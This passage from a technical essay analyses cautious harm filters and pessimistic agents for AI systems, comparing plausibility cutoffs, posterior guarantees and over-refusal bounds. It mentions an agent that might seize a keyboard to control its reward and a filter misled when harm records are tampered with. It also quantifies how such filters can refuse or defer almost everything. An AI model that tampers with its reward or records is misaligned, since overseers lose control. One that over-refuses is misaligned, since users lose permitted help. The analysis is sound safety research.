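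In their main example, a learner draws from a series of urns, each holding five balls. One ball has the same colour in every urn, fixed by a coin toss at the start. A new administrator chooses the other four each time and must include at least one black and one white. After five draws, three of them black, a learner with λ = 0.1 gives the fixed ball a probability between 0.4 and 0.8 of being black. An unexpected draw can widen this range again, and with λ = 0.001 the range is wider after twenty draws than after five, because a longer history leaves room for more interpretations. If 60% of draws are black, the learner eventually becomes sure that the fixed ball is black, but its probability of black on the next draw still ranges from 0.4 to 0.8 because it cannot learn what the next administrator will do. If black stood for harm, the upper probability would stay at 0.8 however much data arrived.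 A filter may face the same difficulty with a chatbot whose users keep changing their behaviour, and no choice of λ removes it.

The cutoff reduces to an older rule at each end of its range. As λ approaches 0, it becomes standard updating, which keeps every hypothesis the data have not contradicted. At λ = 1, only the best fit survives, so one head is enough to convince the learner that the coin always lands heads. Hill (2022), in *Updating confidence in beliefs*, builds a general framework that contains both extremes and avoids the trouble each has learning from complete ignorance. Gong and Meng (2017), in *Judicious Judgment Meets Unsettling Updating*, point out that anyone updating an imprecise model must choose among competing rules, which often lead to incompatible inferences.

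Cattaneo's version discards hypotheses whose relative likelihood is below the cutoff and conditions the rest on the data. He lists several forerunners from the early 1990s, including work by Serafín Moral and Luis de Campos and by Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler. He proves that small changes in the starting set cause only small changes in the updated one, which is not true of the standard rules. He identifies one weakness, that the order of the data can matter when the filter updates in steps.

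Suppose one batch of data is ten times as probable under the best hypothesis as under a rival, and another batch is four times as probable under the rival. Together they give the rival a relative likelihood of 0.4, well above a cutoff of 0.15. But if the first batch arrives first and the filter deletes the rival at 0.1, the second batch cannot bring it back. In the opposite order, both hypotheses survive throughout. The filter can avoid this problem by storing the likelihoods of excluded hypotheses and continuing to update them. Storing the raw data also helps, because designers think of new hypotheses late, and the filter can then score them on all the earlier data. Xu (2025), in *Belief inertia and awareness-evidence commutativity*, worries about this kind of dependence on whether the evidence or the new idea came first.

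Halpern and Leung would drop the cutoff, which they call "somewhat arbitrary". They weight each member by its relative likelihood and apply the weights to expected regret, which is how far an act is expected to fall short of the best available one. A harm filter could similarly multiply each hypothesis's harm probability by its relative likelihood and take the highest product. This removes the sharp boundary, but T then acts as a cutoff. If T is 0.05, even a hypothesis under which harm is certain can't cause a refusal once its relative likelihood falls to 0.05. Such a filter never refuses an action that a cutoff filter with λ = 0.05 would allow.

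### The cutoff in the four-hypothesis example

The relative likelihoods of the four hypotheses are 1, 0.5, 0.1 and 0.5. With λ = 0.15, the filter drops hypothesis 3 and keeps hypothesis 4, so it refuses C and allows B.

| λ | Hypotheses in the set | U(A) | U(B) | U(C) | Refusals at T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| above 0.5 | 1 | 0.001 | 0.001 | 0.001 | none |
| above 0.1, up to 0.5 | 1, 2, 4 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.60 | C |
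| 0.1 or below | 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.01 | 0.20 | 0.60 | B and C |

Prior weight doesn't affect which hypotheses are dropped. Hypothesis 4 had a prior of 0.01, but the table would be the same if its prior had been 0.3 or one in a billion. Hypothesis 3 had nineteen times the prior weight of hypothesis 4 and is still dropped first. No setting of λ makes the filter refuse B without also refusing C.

A designer who distrusts priors may welcome a cutoff based only on likelihood. Martin (2025), in *Possibilistic inferential models*, quotes Ronald Fisher's 1930 remark that likelihood is not a probability but still gives "a rational basis for preferring some values" over others. But the filter cannot penalize a hypothesis for being contrived. A hypothesis that matches the best-fitting one on past data and then predicts a breakdown has a relative likelihood of 1, so the filter admits it at every λ.

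### How long a false alarm lasts

Suppose a wrong hypothesis predicts harm and makes the filter refuse. How long the filter keeps that hypothesis depends on how quickly its likelihood falls relative to that of the true hypothesis.

1. After each observation, take the natural logarithm of the probability that the true hypothesis gave it, and subtract the same figure for the wrong one. The average difference is *d*, measured in nats, the unit of natural logarithms. Bengio and colleagues show that, for independent observations from the same source, *d* equals the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two hypotheses, a standard measure of how easily data can tell one distribution from another.
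2. After *n* observations, the wrong hypothesis has a likelihood of roughly *e*^(−*dn*) relative to the true one.
3. If the true hypothesis is also the best fit, the wrong one drops out when *e*^(−*dn*) falls below λ, which takes about

*n* = ln(1/λ) ÷ *d* observations.

With *d* = 0.05, a false alarm lasts about 38 observations at λ = 0.15, 92 at λ = 0.01 and 276 at λ = one in a million. Lowering λ from 0.01 to one in a million makes the cutoff ten thousand times more tolerant but only triples the length of the false alarm. A very low λ therefore prolongs false alarms relatively little where the data are informative.

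If harm follows 2% of a certain kind of conversation and the wrong hypothesis puts the figure at 10%, *d* is 0.05. The formula gives an average, and results vary a good deal by chance. With no harm in the sample, the 10% hypothesis falls below the cutoff of λ = 0.01 after 55 conversations. Each harmful conversation raises its likelihood ratio fivefold, and it takes another 19 harmless ones to undo that increase.

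Wrong hypotheses about rare harms take much longer to drop. If the true rate is one in a thousand and the wrong hypothesis puts it at two in a thousand, *d* is about 0.0003, and dropping that hypothesis takes about 15,000 observations at the same λ. The delay matters most when T is also very low, since a small error about a rare harm may then be enough to cause a refusal.

The cutoff never drops a hypothesis with *d* = 0, because that hypothesis predicts the same data as the truth and differs only about something nobody has observed. The filter's own refusals can create this situation. Suppose two hypotheses differ only about what happens after the chatbot agrees with a user who believes their family is plotting against them. If the filter withholds every such reply, no new data separate the hypotheses, *d* falls to zero, and the false alarm is permanent unless evidence comes from elsewhere,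 such as older transcripts or a supervised trial. The formula therefore measures persistence in informative observations, which may arrive far more slowly than requests do.

### Measured against the average or against the best

The comparison need not be with the best fit. A filter can instead divide each likelihood by *m*, the prior-weighted average from the contamination formula:

admit hypothesis *i* if *L*(*i*) ÷ *m* ≥ δ

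This ratio equals the hypothesis's posterior divided by its prior, so the filter drops a hypothesis once its weight falls below δ times its prior weight. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas (2020), in *Confidence sequences for sampling without replacement*, prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, this rule never drops the true hypothesis, however many checks there are. The proof uses Ville's inequality, which limits the chance that a gambler's money in a fair game ever grows large. Every hypothesis needs some prior weight, but nobody has to know how much the true one has.

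A bad prior widens the set, but the guarantee still holds. Waudby-Smith and Ramdas show this with an urn of 650 green balls and 350 red ones. The set of plausible values for the number of green balls is narrowest when the prior peaks at the true number and wider when the prior puts almost no weight there. In one run of their method at the 95% level, 61 draws are enough to establish that green balls outnumber red.

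Comparison with the best fit carries no such guarantee. For example, a list might contain the true hypothesis, that a coin is fair, plus one hypothesis for each of the 128 possible results of seven tosses, each predicting its own result with certainty. After seven tosses, one of the 128 has a likelihood of 1, while the true hypothesis has a likelihood of 1/128, or 0.0078. At λ = 0.01, the filter always drops the true hypothesis. If that was the hypothesis that predicted harm, the filter may now allow the harmful action. Comparison with the average is less prone to this error. With equal priors on all 129 hypotheses, *m* is also 1/128, so the true hypothesis has a ratio of 1 and the filter keeps it.

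For *N* equally weighted hypotheses, a lower cutoff restores the guarantee:

1. The average *m* is at least the highest likelihood divided by *N*, because the best hypothesis alone contributes that much.
2. If the truth has a likelihood of at least δ × *m*, it therefore has at least δ/*N* times the highest likelihood.
3. The condition in step 2 holds at every check with probability at least 1 − δ, so a best-fit filter with λ = δ/*N* also keeps the truth with that probability.

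For the four-hypothesis list and δ = 0.05, this gives λ = 0.0125, and the filter refuses both B and C. With a million hypotheses, λ falls to 5 × 10⁻⁸. At *d* = 0.05, a wrong hypothesis then lasts about 336 observations, compared with 60 at an uncorrected λ of 0.05. Comparison with the average does not escape this cost. Once the data have singled out the truth, *m* is roughly the prior of the truth times its likelihood, so a wrong hypothesis leaves after about

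*n* = [ln(1/δ) + ln(1 ÷ prior of the truth)] ÷ *d* observations.

With a million hypotheses of equal prior weight, the wait is again 336. The average has a shorter wait if the prior gives the true hypothesis more weight. With a starting weight of 0.1, the wait is only 106.

At the same numerical cutoff, comparing hypotheses with the average likelihood, *m*, keeps at least as many as comparing them with the best fit, because *m* is never above the highest likelihood. Bickel (2014), in *Inference after checking multiple Bayesian models for data conflict*, measures the evidence against a model in bits, where each bit is a factor of two, and calls three bits "strong". He compares each model with an alternative averaged over a prior and reports that this has calibration advantages over comparison with the best model. In the four-hypothesis example, the evidence against hypothesis 3 is 3.3 bits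 relative to the best fit and 2.8 bits relative to *m*. A designer who drops hypotheses at three bits would therefore drop hypothesis 3 and allow B when comparing with the best fit, but keep hypothesis 3 and refuse B when comparing with *m*. Anyone who publishes a cutoff should therefore specify which comparison it uses.

Many statistical models have continuous parameters instead of a list of hypotheses, so there is no *N* to divide by. If the model is smooth and the sample is large, −2 times the logarithm of the truth's relative likelihood approximately follows a chi-square distribution, with one degree of freedom per parameter. The cutoff is then λ = *e*^(−*c*/2), where *c* is the chi-square value for the desired coverage. For one parameter and 95% coverage, *c* is 3.84 and λ is about 0.15. Epstein and Schneider chose the value this way in their study of investors.

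| Number of parameters | λ for 95% coverage | λ for 99% coverage |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.15 | 0.036 |
| 2 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| 5 | 0.004 | 0.0005 |
| 10 | 0.0001 | 0.000009 |

The effect of setting λ to 0.15 therefore depends on the number of parameters. In a model with ten parameters, it would keep the true hypothesis only about 4% of the time. Large neural networks have billions of parameters and are not smooth in the required sense, so the table doesn't directly apply to them.

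The chi-square figures also assume a single check at a sample size fixed in advance. A filter that checks after every observation has many more chances to drop the true hypothesis by bad luck. In a simple one-parameter model with a fixed λ, it is certain to do so at some point, although the true hypothesis later returns if the filter has kept its score. *Universal Inference* (2019) gives a fix that works at any stopping time. Roughly, it scores each observation using the best fit to the earlier observations only, so the competing hypothesis is never fitted to the observation being scored. In the coin example, none of the 128 tailored hypotheses could then score well just because it was chosen after the tosses to match them.

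A cutoff with either denominator keeps hypotheses that the data have not tested. Before any observation, every hypothesis has a ratio of exactly 1, whatever its prior. Suppose that, for each reply in an endless sequence, the set includes a hypothesis that only that reply is harmful. Each harmless reply refutes only the hypothesis about that reply. As long as no reply has done harm, the hypotheses about later replies fit the data perfectly and stay in the set. The filter therefore refuses every time, even if the designer gave these hypotheses a combined prior weight of one in a billion.

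## Posterior cutoffs and the guarantee they buy

A filter can avoid these endless refusals by selecting hypotheses by posterior weight, which depends on the prior as well as the fit. Suppose an ordinary hypothesis has half of the prior weight and also fits the harmless replies perfectly. The hypotheses that each predict harm from one later reply then never hold more than about two billionths of the posterior in total, so a filter with a 1% cutoff excludes them all. There is also a proof that a posterior cutoff will probably keep the true hypothesis in the set, but it depends on the true hypothesis's prior weight, which nobody knows and which may be extremely small.

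### Three rules

Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, designed an agent that adds hypotheses to a set in descending order of posterior weight until their total weight exceeds a threshold β, such as 0.95. The agent then chooses the plan with the best worst-case reward across the set. A harm filter can build a set the same way and use the highest probability of harm that any hypothesis in it assigns.

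Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, replaced the running total with a test of each hypothesis, and the 2024 paper by Bengio and colleagues uses the same test in a harm filter:

admit hypothesis *i* if its posterior ≥ α × (its own posterior + the posteriors of all hypotheses ranked above it)

Further down the ranking, the posteriors shrink and the running total grows, so once one hypothesis fails the test, all those below it fail too. Both rules therefore admit an unbroken run from the top of the ranking. In the four-hypothesis example, they give these results:

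| Hypotheses in the set | Posterior cutoff α | Mass threshold β | Refusals at T = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | above 0.231 | below 0.742 | none |
| 1, 2 | above 0.028, up to 0.231 | from 0.742 to 0.964 | none |
| 1, 2, 3 | above 0.0074, up to 0.028 | from 0.964 to 0.993 | B |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 0.0074 or below | 0.993 or above | B and C |

At α = 0.01, the filter refuses B and allows C. With a likelihood-ratio cutoff of 0.15, it refuses C and allows B. With a mass threshold of 0.95, it allows all three actions, and with a threshold of 0.99, it refuses B. No setting of α or β makes the filter refuse C without also refusing B.

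The two rules can differ considerably on other lists. If one hypothesis has 96% of the posterior and a rival has 4%, a mass threshold of 0.95 drops the rival and a posterior cutoff of 0.01 keeps it. If a thousand hypotheses have equal weight, the mass threshold admits 951 of them and the posterior cutoff only 100. The filter leaves out the other 900, which are just as credible, only because of how it breaks ties.

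The 2024 paper also has a rule that needs no set and no cutoff. For each action, the filter finds the hypothesis with the largest product of posterior weight and harm probability, and compares that hypothesis's harm probability with T. For action B, the largest product is 0.028 × 0.20, from hypothesis 3, so the filter uses 0.20 and refuses. For action C, it is 0.0074 × 0.60, from hypothesis 4, so the filter uses 0.60 and also refuses. For action A, hypothesis 1 has the largest product, so the filter uses its harm probability of 0.001 and allows the action.

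Under this product rule, a hypothesis that predicts more harm needs less weight to cause a refusal. Hypothesis 4 would decide the verdict on C until its posterior fell to about 0.15%. But the rule can be less cautious than averaging. Suppose hypothesis 2 gives some action a harm probability of 0.10 and the other three give it 0.04. The product is 0.030 for hypothesis 1 and 0.022 for hypothesis 2, so the filter uses hypothesis 1's harm probability of 0.04 and allows the action. An averaging filter would refuse it, because the posterior average is 0.053.

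### Why the truth stays in the set

Let *w* be the prior weight of the true hypothesis and *v* its posterior weight at some later time. Unlucky data can lower *v*, and Bengio and colleagues prove a limit on how far it can fall by tracking 1/*v*.

1. When an observation *z* arrives, Bayes' rule multiplies *v* by the probability that the truth gave to *z*, and divides it by the average probability that all the hypotheses gave to *z*, weighted by their current posteriors. So 1/*v* changes by the factor average(*z*) ÷ truth(*z*).
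2. If the truth generates the data, *z* occurs with probability truth(*z*). The expected factor is the sum of truth(*z*) × average(*z*) ÷ truth(*z*) over all observations that the truth allows. The truth's probabilities cancel, and the averages that remain add up to at most 1. So 1/*v* does not rise on average. Mathematicians call such a quantity a supermartingale.
3. Ville's inequality says that a supermartingale that never goes negative has at most a 1/*c* chance of ever reaching *c* times its starting value. Here the starting value is 1/*w*. With *c* = 1/δ, the chance that *v* ever falls to δ × *w* or lower is at most δ.
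4. The running total in the posterior cutoff never exceeds 1, so the filter admits every hypothesis with a posterior of at least α. If α is below δ × *w*, the truth therefore stays in the set at every check with probability at least 1 − δ.
5. While the truth is in the set, U(*a*) is at least the true harm probability of every action *a*, so the filter makes no missed harms.

A coin flip shows why the second step works. Suppose the coin is fair, a rival hypothesis gives it a 90% chance of heads, and the true and rival hypotheses each have a posterior of 0.5, so 1/*v* is 2. Heads lowers the true hypothesis's posterior to 0.357 and raises 1/*v* to 2.8. Tails raises the posterior to 0.833 and lowers 1/*v* to 1.2. Heads and tails are equally likely, so the average of 1/*v* after the flip is still 2.

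Bengio and colleagues state steps 3 to 5 as Propositions 4.2, 4.4 and 4.5. The guarantee doesn't require the observations to be independent or to come from a stable source, and it covers the whole deployment at once. That makes it much stronger than the guarantee from chi-square cutoffs for likelihood ratios, which assume a single check.

The chance that the filter drops the true hypothesis is at most α ÷ *w*, so a given α protects some hypotheses better than others. With α = 0.01 in the example, this limit is 2% if hypothesis 1 is true, 3.3% for hypothesis 2 and 5.3% for hypothesis 3. For hypothesis 4 it is 100%, which is no protection, and the filter has already dropped it. To protect all four at δ = 0.05, the designer needs an α below 0.0005 (0.05 × 0.01), and the filter then refuses both B and C.

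The rule from Waudby-Smith and Ramdas compares each hypothesis's posterior with its prior. It uses the same inequality and does not require knowing *w*, but it can admit infinitely many hypotheses, as it does with the endless sequence of replies. The posterior cutoff always admits a finite number, because each new hypothesis must raise the running total of posterior probability by a factor of at least 1 ÷ (1 − α), and that total cannot exceed 1. If the leading hypothesis has half of the posterior, at most 69 hypotheses can pass a cutoff of 0.01.

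No proof can relax step 3 in general. Bengio and colleagues construct a case with two hypotheses that disagree only about the first observation. It is certain to be a 1 under the rival hypothesis, but has probability δ of being a 1 under the true one. If δ = 0.01 and the truth has a prior of 0.01, there is a 1% chance that the first observation is a 1 and the truth's posterior falls to about 0.0001. Later data cannot raise it again, because the two hypotheses agree about everything that follows. A filter with α = 0.001 would then exclude the truth permanently.

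The product rule has a weaker guarantee, Proposition 3.3, which holds once the truth has the largest posterior. If the rule selects hypothesis *j*, then

posterior(truth) × *h*(*j*) ≥ posterior(*j*) × *h*(*j*) ≥ posterior(truth) × *h*(truth)

and dividing by posterior(truth) shows that *h*(*j*) is at least the true harm probability. If the observations are independent and come from one source, the truth eventually takes the lead and keeps it. The proof does not say when. Until then the filter may miss harms, as it would in the case above if hypothesis 2 were true and the action carried a 10% risk.

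For data of any kind, Proposition 4.3 shows that the true harm probability is at most the largest product divided by δ × *w*, again with probability at least 1 − δ. This bound is often useless. For action A with δ = 0.05, it is 0.03 if the truth has a prior of 0.5. If the truth has a prior of 0.01, the bound is 1.5, which rules nothing out because no probability exceeds 1.

### What the guarantee costs

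Under a prior that halves with every extra bit, a hypothesis that takes 100 bits to write down, about twelve characters of ordinary text, has a prior of 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about 8 × 10⁻³¹. If that hypothesis is true and δ is 0.01, α must be below about 8 × 10⁻³³. If the true hypothesis takes a kilobyte, α must be below about 10⁻²⁴¹⁰.

Such a low cutoff also admits contrived hypotheses that copy the leading one but add an exception saying that the next action does harm. If the exception takes *k* bits, the copy's posterior stays at 2⁻ᵏ times that of the leading hypothesis. At α = 8 × 10⁻³³, once the leading hypothesis has nearly all the posterior, the filter admits every such exception of up to about 106 bits. It therefore refuses any action that the hypothesis language can describe within that length, however many similar actions have turned out harmless.

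Cohen and Hutter rely on exceptions of this kind to make their agent safe. Their agent can act or defer to a mentor, which may be a human or a policy already known to be safe. They prove that, for any event that has never happened before, a sufficiently high β will probably stop the agent from causing it.

1. Imagine a world that matches the true one until the event happens and gives zero reward forever afterwards.
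2. Until the event happens, both worlds fit the data equally well. Their posteriors therefore keep the same ratio as their priors, *c*.
3. If the imagined world is in the set, any plan that causes the event at once has a worst-case value of zero. The agent picks another plan or, if every plan has a worst-case value of zero, defers to the mentor.
4. The imagined world is in the set whenever its posterior exceeds 1 − β. By the supermartingale argument, the chance that this ever fails is at most (1 − β) ÷ (*c* × *w*).

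The designers only need a limit on how much computation it takes to recognise the event, so that the imagined world is among the agent's hypotheses. They do not need to define the event, which is an advantage over a filter that needs a definition of harm. But the theorem applies equally to catastrophes and to harmless new events. A β high enough to prevent a catastrophe that takes 50 bits to describe also prevents every harmless new event that takes 50 bits or fewer. With a 100-bit true world and δ = 0.01, 1 − β would have to be about 7 × 10⁻⁴⁸ to prevent that 50-bit catastrophe.

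Cohen acknowledged this problem in a forum post with the same title as the paper, writing that he did not know how useful the agent would be at a level of pessimism where people could be confident that it was safe (michaelcohen, 2020). Rohin Shah, commenting on the post, took this to mean that the agent might always defer to its mentor and so be useless.

One reply is that avoiding a particular danger may take less caution than the theorems require. In Cohen's example, an agent considers two hypotheses about its reward: that it depends on how satisfied the operators are, or that it depends on which keys someone presses on a certain computer. An agent sure of the second might seize the keyboard. If it also keeps the first hypothesis in its set, it can see that this plan could earn it very little, and Cohen expects a much lower β to be enough for that. This is plausible for dangers that a fairly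 probable hypothesis predicts, but a lower β offers no protection against dangers that only improbable hypotheses predict, which are the reason for having a very wide set.

The other reply is to collect data before relying on the guarantee. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda suggest letting a human demonstrator act for a while and then treating the posterior as the new prior. If each observation halves the weight of the rivals relative to the truth, 90 observations raise the truth's weight from 2⁻¹⁰⁰ to about 0.001, and α can then be about 10⁻⁵. They also note that this fails when many hypotheses agree with the truth almost everywhere and each departs from it at a different time, because every observation then removes only one of them. Hypotheses that predict harm from some future action are like this, so early data may do little to remove them. Either way, the designer still has to estimate the weight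 of the truth.

The filter's answer is also hard to compute. At α = 8 × 10⁻³³, the limit on the size of the set is about 9 × 10³¹ hypotheses if the leader has half of the posterior. Bengio and colleagues note that the set is much harder to approximate than the posterior, and they suggest training a neural network to propose cautious but plausible hypotheses. michaelcohen had a similar idea, in which an adversary looks for a simple account of past observations under which the agent's plan turns out badly. Such a search can miss the most alarming member of the set, but the guarantee in step 5 assumes that the filter has found it.

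### Asking instead of refusing

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda also limit how often a cautious system has to stop. Their system imitates a human demonstrator, and its hypotheses are models of how that person behaves. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any model in its set gives that action. If the models disagree, these lowest probabilities add up to less than 1, and the remainder is the probability that the system asks the demonstrator to choose. For example, if one model gives two actions probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 and another gives them 0.6 and 0.4, the system takes the first action with probability 0.6, takes the second with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3.

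Let θ be the probability of asking at a given step, |*A*| the number of possible actions, and *w* the prior weight of the correct model. Then

expected sum of θ³ over all steps ≤ |*A*| × α⁻³ × (24/*w* + 12)

The right-hand side is finite, so the probability of asking must tend to zero. Cohen and Hutter had already proved this for the mentor in their 2020 design, but without a finite bound. The system may still never stop asking questions. If θ were 1/√*t* at step *t*, the sum of θ³ would be only 2.6, but the system would ask about 2,000 questions in the first million steps and would keep asking indefinitely.

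The bound is also very large. With two actions, *w* = 0.5 and α = 0.01, it is 1.2 × 10⁸. Every step where θ is at least 1/2 adds at least 1/8 to the sum, so the bound allows nearly a billion such steps. If the set must also keep the correct model, α must be below δ × *w*, and the bound then grows with the fourth power of 1/*w*. For a 100-bit model and δ = 0.01, it is about 10¹²⁸.

Such a figure is a poor guide to how often a real system would ask. In a toy example with about half a million models, seventeen actions and α = 10⁻¹⁴, the bound is about 2 × 10⁵⁰ if the models start with equal weight. The simulated imitator asked fewer than 500 questions on average in 32,768 steps. Cohen and colleagues call the dependence on α "unfortunate" and do not know whether it can be improved.

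The theorem works because the imitator queries the demonstrator when its models predict different actions, and the demonstrator's choice is then evidence against the models that gave it a low probability. A filter that only refuses gets no such evidence about the actions it blocks, so its false alarms can be permanent.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, as data accumulate, all the hypotheses that remain in the set for a fixed β come to agree with the truth about future observations. But this agreement covers only what follows from the agent's actual behavior. If the agent never takes an action, its hypotheses need not agree about the consequences. A filter that sent blocked actions to a reviewer and learned from reliable verdicts would be closer to the imitator's situation, although the theorem covers imitation, not harm prediction.

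### If the truth is not on the list

All these guarantees assume realizability, meaning that the list of hypotheses contains a correct account of everything relevant to harm. *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary*, an unsigned draft note on the 2024 paper, objects that nobody can check this assumption independently. Checking it would require knowing that the system's model of the world is adequate, and the guarantee was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. The note adds that the bound has no approximate version that would still hold if the assumption failed.

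Bengio and colleagues give an example of what can then happen to the posterior. Suppose a coin is fair, but the list contains only two hypotheses, that it lands heads 60% of the time and that it lands heads 40% of the time. Both are equally wrong, and the difference between their log-likelihoods is a random walk, so the posterior will infinitely often be concentrated almost entirely on one hypothesis, and infinitely often on the other. With equal priors and α = 0.01, the filter drops one hypothesis whenever the numbers of heads and tails differ by at least 12. After 10,000 tosses, the chance of such a difference is about nine in ten. If only one of the hypotheses predicts harm from some action, the filter will switch between refusing and allowing it for no good reason.

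The usual reply is to make the list so broad that it almost certainly contains the truth. Cohen and Hutter point to the set of all world models that a computer can approximate from below, which they consider large enough to make this assumption harmless. In their 2026 paper, Bengio and colleagues allow hypotheses of any length in natural language, mathematics and computer code, and argue that this covers every known scientific model. This answers part of the objection, since one can have good reason to think that a very broad list contains the truth without knowing which member it is. But a broader list has to spread its prior more thinly, and the truth may then have so little weight that α must be tiny and the filter refuses almost everything. It is therefore hard to make realizability more plausible without making the filter refuse more often.

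Other replies accept that the list of hypotheses may be incomplete. The 2024 paper notes that, with independent data from one source, the posterior will concentrate on the hypotheses whose predictions are closest to the truth. This is somewhat reassuring about prediction, but the closest hypothesis overall may still be badly wrong about a rare harm. The paper also proposes, as future work, bounds that need only partial explanations, just as a person can explain what might go wrong without a theory of the whole world. Cohen and colleagues concede that realizability is infeasible in many contexts. They think an imitator would plausibly keep a bad event improbable if the best available model of the demonstrator did so, but they have not proved it.

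Even a complete list leaves a problem with how people record harm. Suppose the chatbot's designers count a user as harmed only if someone files a complaint. One hypothesis predicts actual harm and another predicts complaints. As long as every harmed user complains, the two fit the data equally well and their relative weights don't change. Once some harmed users stay silent, the hypothesis about complaints fits the records better, and the one about actual harm may drop out of the set. Bengio and colleagues offer a partial defence. With a low enough α, both hypotheses are in the set until the records first go wrong. If the hypothesis about actual harm also counts tampering with the records as harm, the filter can refuse the first attempt to tamper. This doesn't help if the records go wrong by accident, because the filter then has no action to refuse.

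### One posterior and a margin

The 2026 design, from researchers at LawZero and other institutions, trains a neural network to approximate the Bayesian posterior instead of searching through a set of hypotheses. It blocks an answer if releasing that answer would raise the network's log-odds of harm by at least the margin.

The paper writes this margin as α, but the margin limits added harm and does not determine which hypotheses are credible.

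To show how the margin works, the four-hypothesis example also needs the probability of harm if the filter withholds the answer. Suppose this probability is the same under every hypothesis.

| | Action A | Action B | Action C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average harm if released | 0.0014 | 0.0073 | 0.0064 |
| Rise in log-odds if withholding carries a risk of 0.001 | 0.32 | 2.0 | 1.9 |
| Rise in log-odds if withholding carries a risk of 0.005 | none | 0.39 | 0.24 |

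With a margin of 1 and a background risk of 0.001, the filter blocks B and C and releases A, the same result as using all four hypotheses at T = 0.05. If the background risk is 0.005 instead, with the same hypotheses and weights, the filter releases all three. The same margin can therefore make the filter as cautious as a wide set would where harm is otherwise rare, but less cautious where harm is more common.

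At a background risk of 0.001, a hypothesis under which harm is certain can trigger this margin with about 0.17% of the posterior, compared with about 5% for averaging at T = 0.05. Hypotheses with far less than 0.17% still have practically no influence. The filter therefore avoids refusals caused by contrived exceptions, but it also loses the guarantee when the true hypothesis has very little weight.

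The margin also allows for errors in the network. Computing the exact posterior is usually impossible, so the network's estimate may be too low. If the designer knows roughly how large the error can be, a smaller margin can make up for it. This protects against errors in estimating the posterior, but not against a posterior that is itself wrong because the data or the prior were poor. Bengio and colleagues say that their safety argument holds relative to the posterior, and that whether the data reveal the relevant hazards is a separate question. Their main theorem bounds the chance that training produces a network whose errors combine to let a serious harm through, provided that such networks are rare to begin with and training does not make them much more common. The theorem does not cover errors that arise simply from too little data.

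Small increases can also accumulate, as they can under a fixed threshold. If 25 answers each add 0.2 to the log-odds of the same harm and the effects add up, a background risk of 0.001 rises to about 13%, even though each answer is well within a margin of 1. Bengio and colleagues have to assume that the filter meets their limit for the whole deployment, and they leave open how to divide that limit among answers.

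## What theory says about how much must be refused

A plausibility cutoff determines which hypotheses are in the set, but users notice only how often the system refuses. The filter refuses an action if at least one hypothesis in the set gives it a harm probability above T. In the four-hypothesis example, hypothesis 3 puts B above T and hypothesis 4 puts C above T, so admitting both hypotheses leads to two refusals. If both had put only B above T, there would be one refusal.

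### Number and overlap

Suppose the set contains *K* hypotheses and each wrongly predicts harm from 1% of harmless actions. If their errors are independent, the filter refuses a harmless action with probability 1 − 0.99^*K*. The table compares this probability with the two extremes.

| Hypotheses in the set | All condemn the same actions | Independent errors | As little overlap as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
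| 10 | 1% | 9.6% | 10% |
| 50 | 1% | 39% | 50% |
| 500 | 1% | 99% | 100% |

If hypotheses err independently, a filter that uses 500 of them can keep its over-refusal rate to 5% only if each wrongly flags no more than about one harmless action in 10,000. A posterior cutoff of 0.01 helps somewhat, since it admits at most 69 hypotheses when the leading one has half of the posterior. But if each of those 69 independently flagged 1% of harmless actions, the filter would still block half of all harmless actions.

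Real hypotheses are unlikely to err independently. If the 500 fall into ten families, and the members of each family flag the same actions, the filter refuses 9.6% of harmless actions, as it would with ten independent hypotheses. Errors may also cluster on unusual cases. Suppose 2% of harmless actions look unusual, and each hypothesis flags a random half of those and no other harmless actions. Each is still wrong about 1% of harmless actions, but the filter can never refuse more than 2% of them, however many hypotheses it includes. A designer therefore can't predict the refusal rate well from the number of hypotheses without also knowing how much their errors overlap.

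### Answering only where the survivors agree

Learning theory has a formal version of this problem. *On the Foundations of Noise-free Selective Classification* (El-Yaniv and Wiener, 2010) studies a classifier that may decline to answer. The classifier has a list of hypotheses, one of which is always right, and a set of past cases with correct yes-or-no labels. It discards every hypothesis that contradicts a label, and answers a new case only if all the remaining hypotheses agree. For a harm filter, the labels would be "condemned" and "not condemned".

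This classifier never makes a mistake, because the true hypothesis is always among the survivors. El-Yaniv and Wiener prove that no other rule with the same guarantee can answer more cases. If a rule answered a case on which two survivors disagree, the answer might be wrong, because either survivor could be the true hypothesis. By the same reasoning, a harm filter that is certain never to miss a harm must refuse every action that is harmful under at least one surviving hypothesis. Its designer can reduce over-refusal only by collecting more data or by accepting some chance of missing a harm.

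For *N* hypotheses and *n* randomly drawn labelled cases, the share of cases on which the classifier abstains is, with probability at least 1 − δ, no more than

[0.693 × *N* + ln(1/δ)] ÷ *n*

With 1,000 hypotheses, 10,000 cases and δ = 0.05, the bound on the abstention rate is 7%. A classifier that picked any one surviving hypothesis and always answered would be wrong at most 0.1% of the time, because its bound contains ln *N* instead of *N*. Going by these two bounds, guaranteeing no mistakes could require about seventy abstentions for each mistake prevented.

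The abstention bound is close to the best possible for lists in general. El-Yaniv and Wiener construct a bad case in which each hypothesis labels a different single action harmful, much like the endless sequence of replies that made the likelihood-ratio cutoff fail. With the same numbers, there is at least a one-in-four chance that the classifier abstains on at least 1.2% of cases.

An infinite list can lead to much more abstention. In another of their examples, the cases are points on two arcs that bulge towards each other, and each hypothesis is a straight line that separates "yes" from "no". A new point on an arc sticks out beyond the line joining its neighbours, so some line that fits all the data puts it on the wrong side. The classifier therefore abstains on every new point, however much data it has, even though any single line that fits the data would soon be right about nearly all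 of them. This result depends on where the points lie, and if they come from a mixture of a finite number of normal distributions, the abstention rate falls to zero as the data grows.

### How fast disagreement shrinks

The disagreement region of a set of hypotheses is the set of cases on which at least two members give different answers. If the true hypothesis is in the set, every over-refusal falls in this region, because the action is allowed under the true hypothesis but forbidden under some other member. The over-refusal rate therefore cannot exceed the probability of the region.

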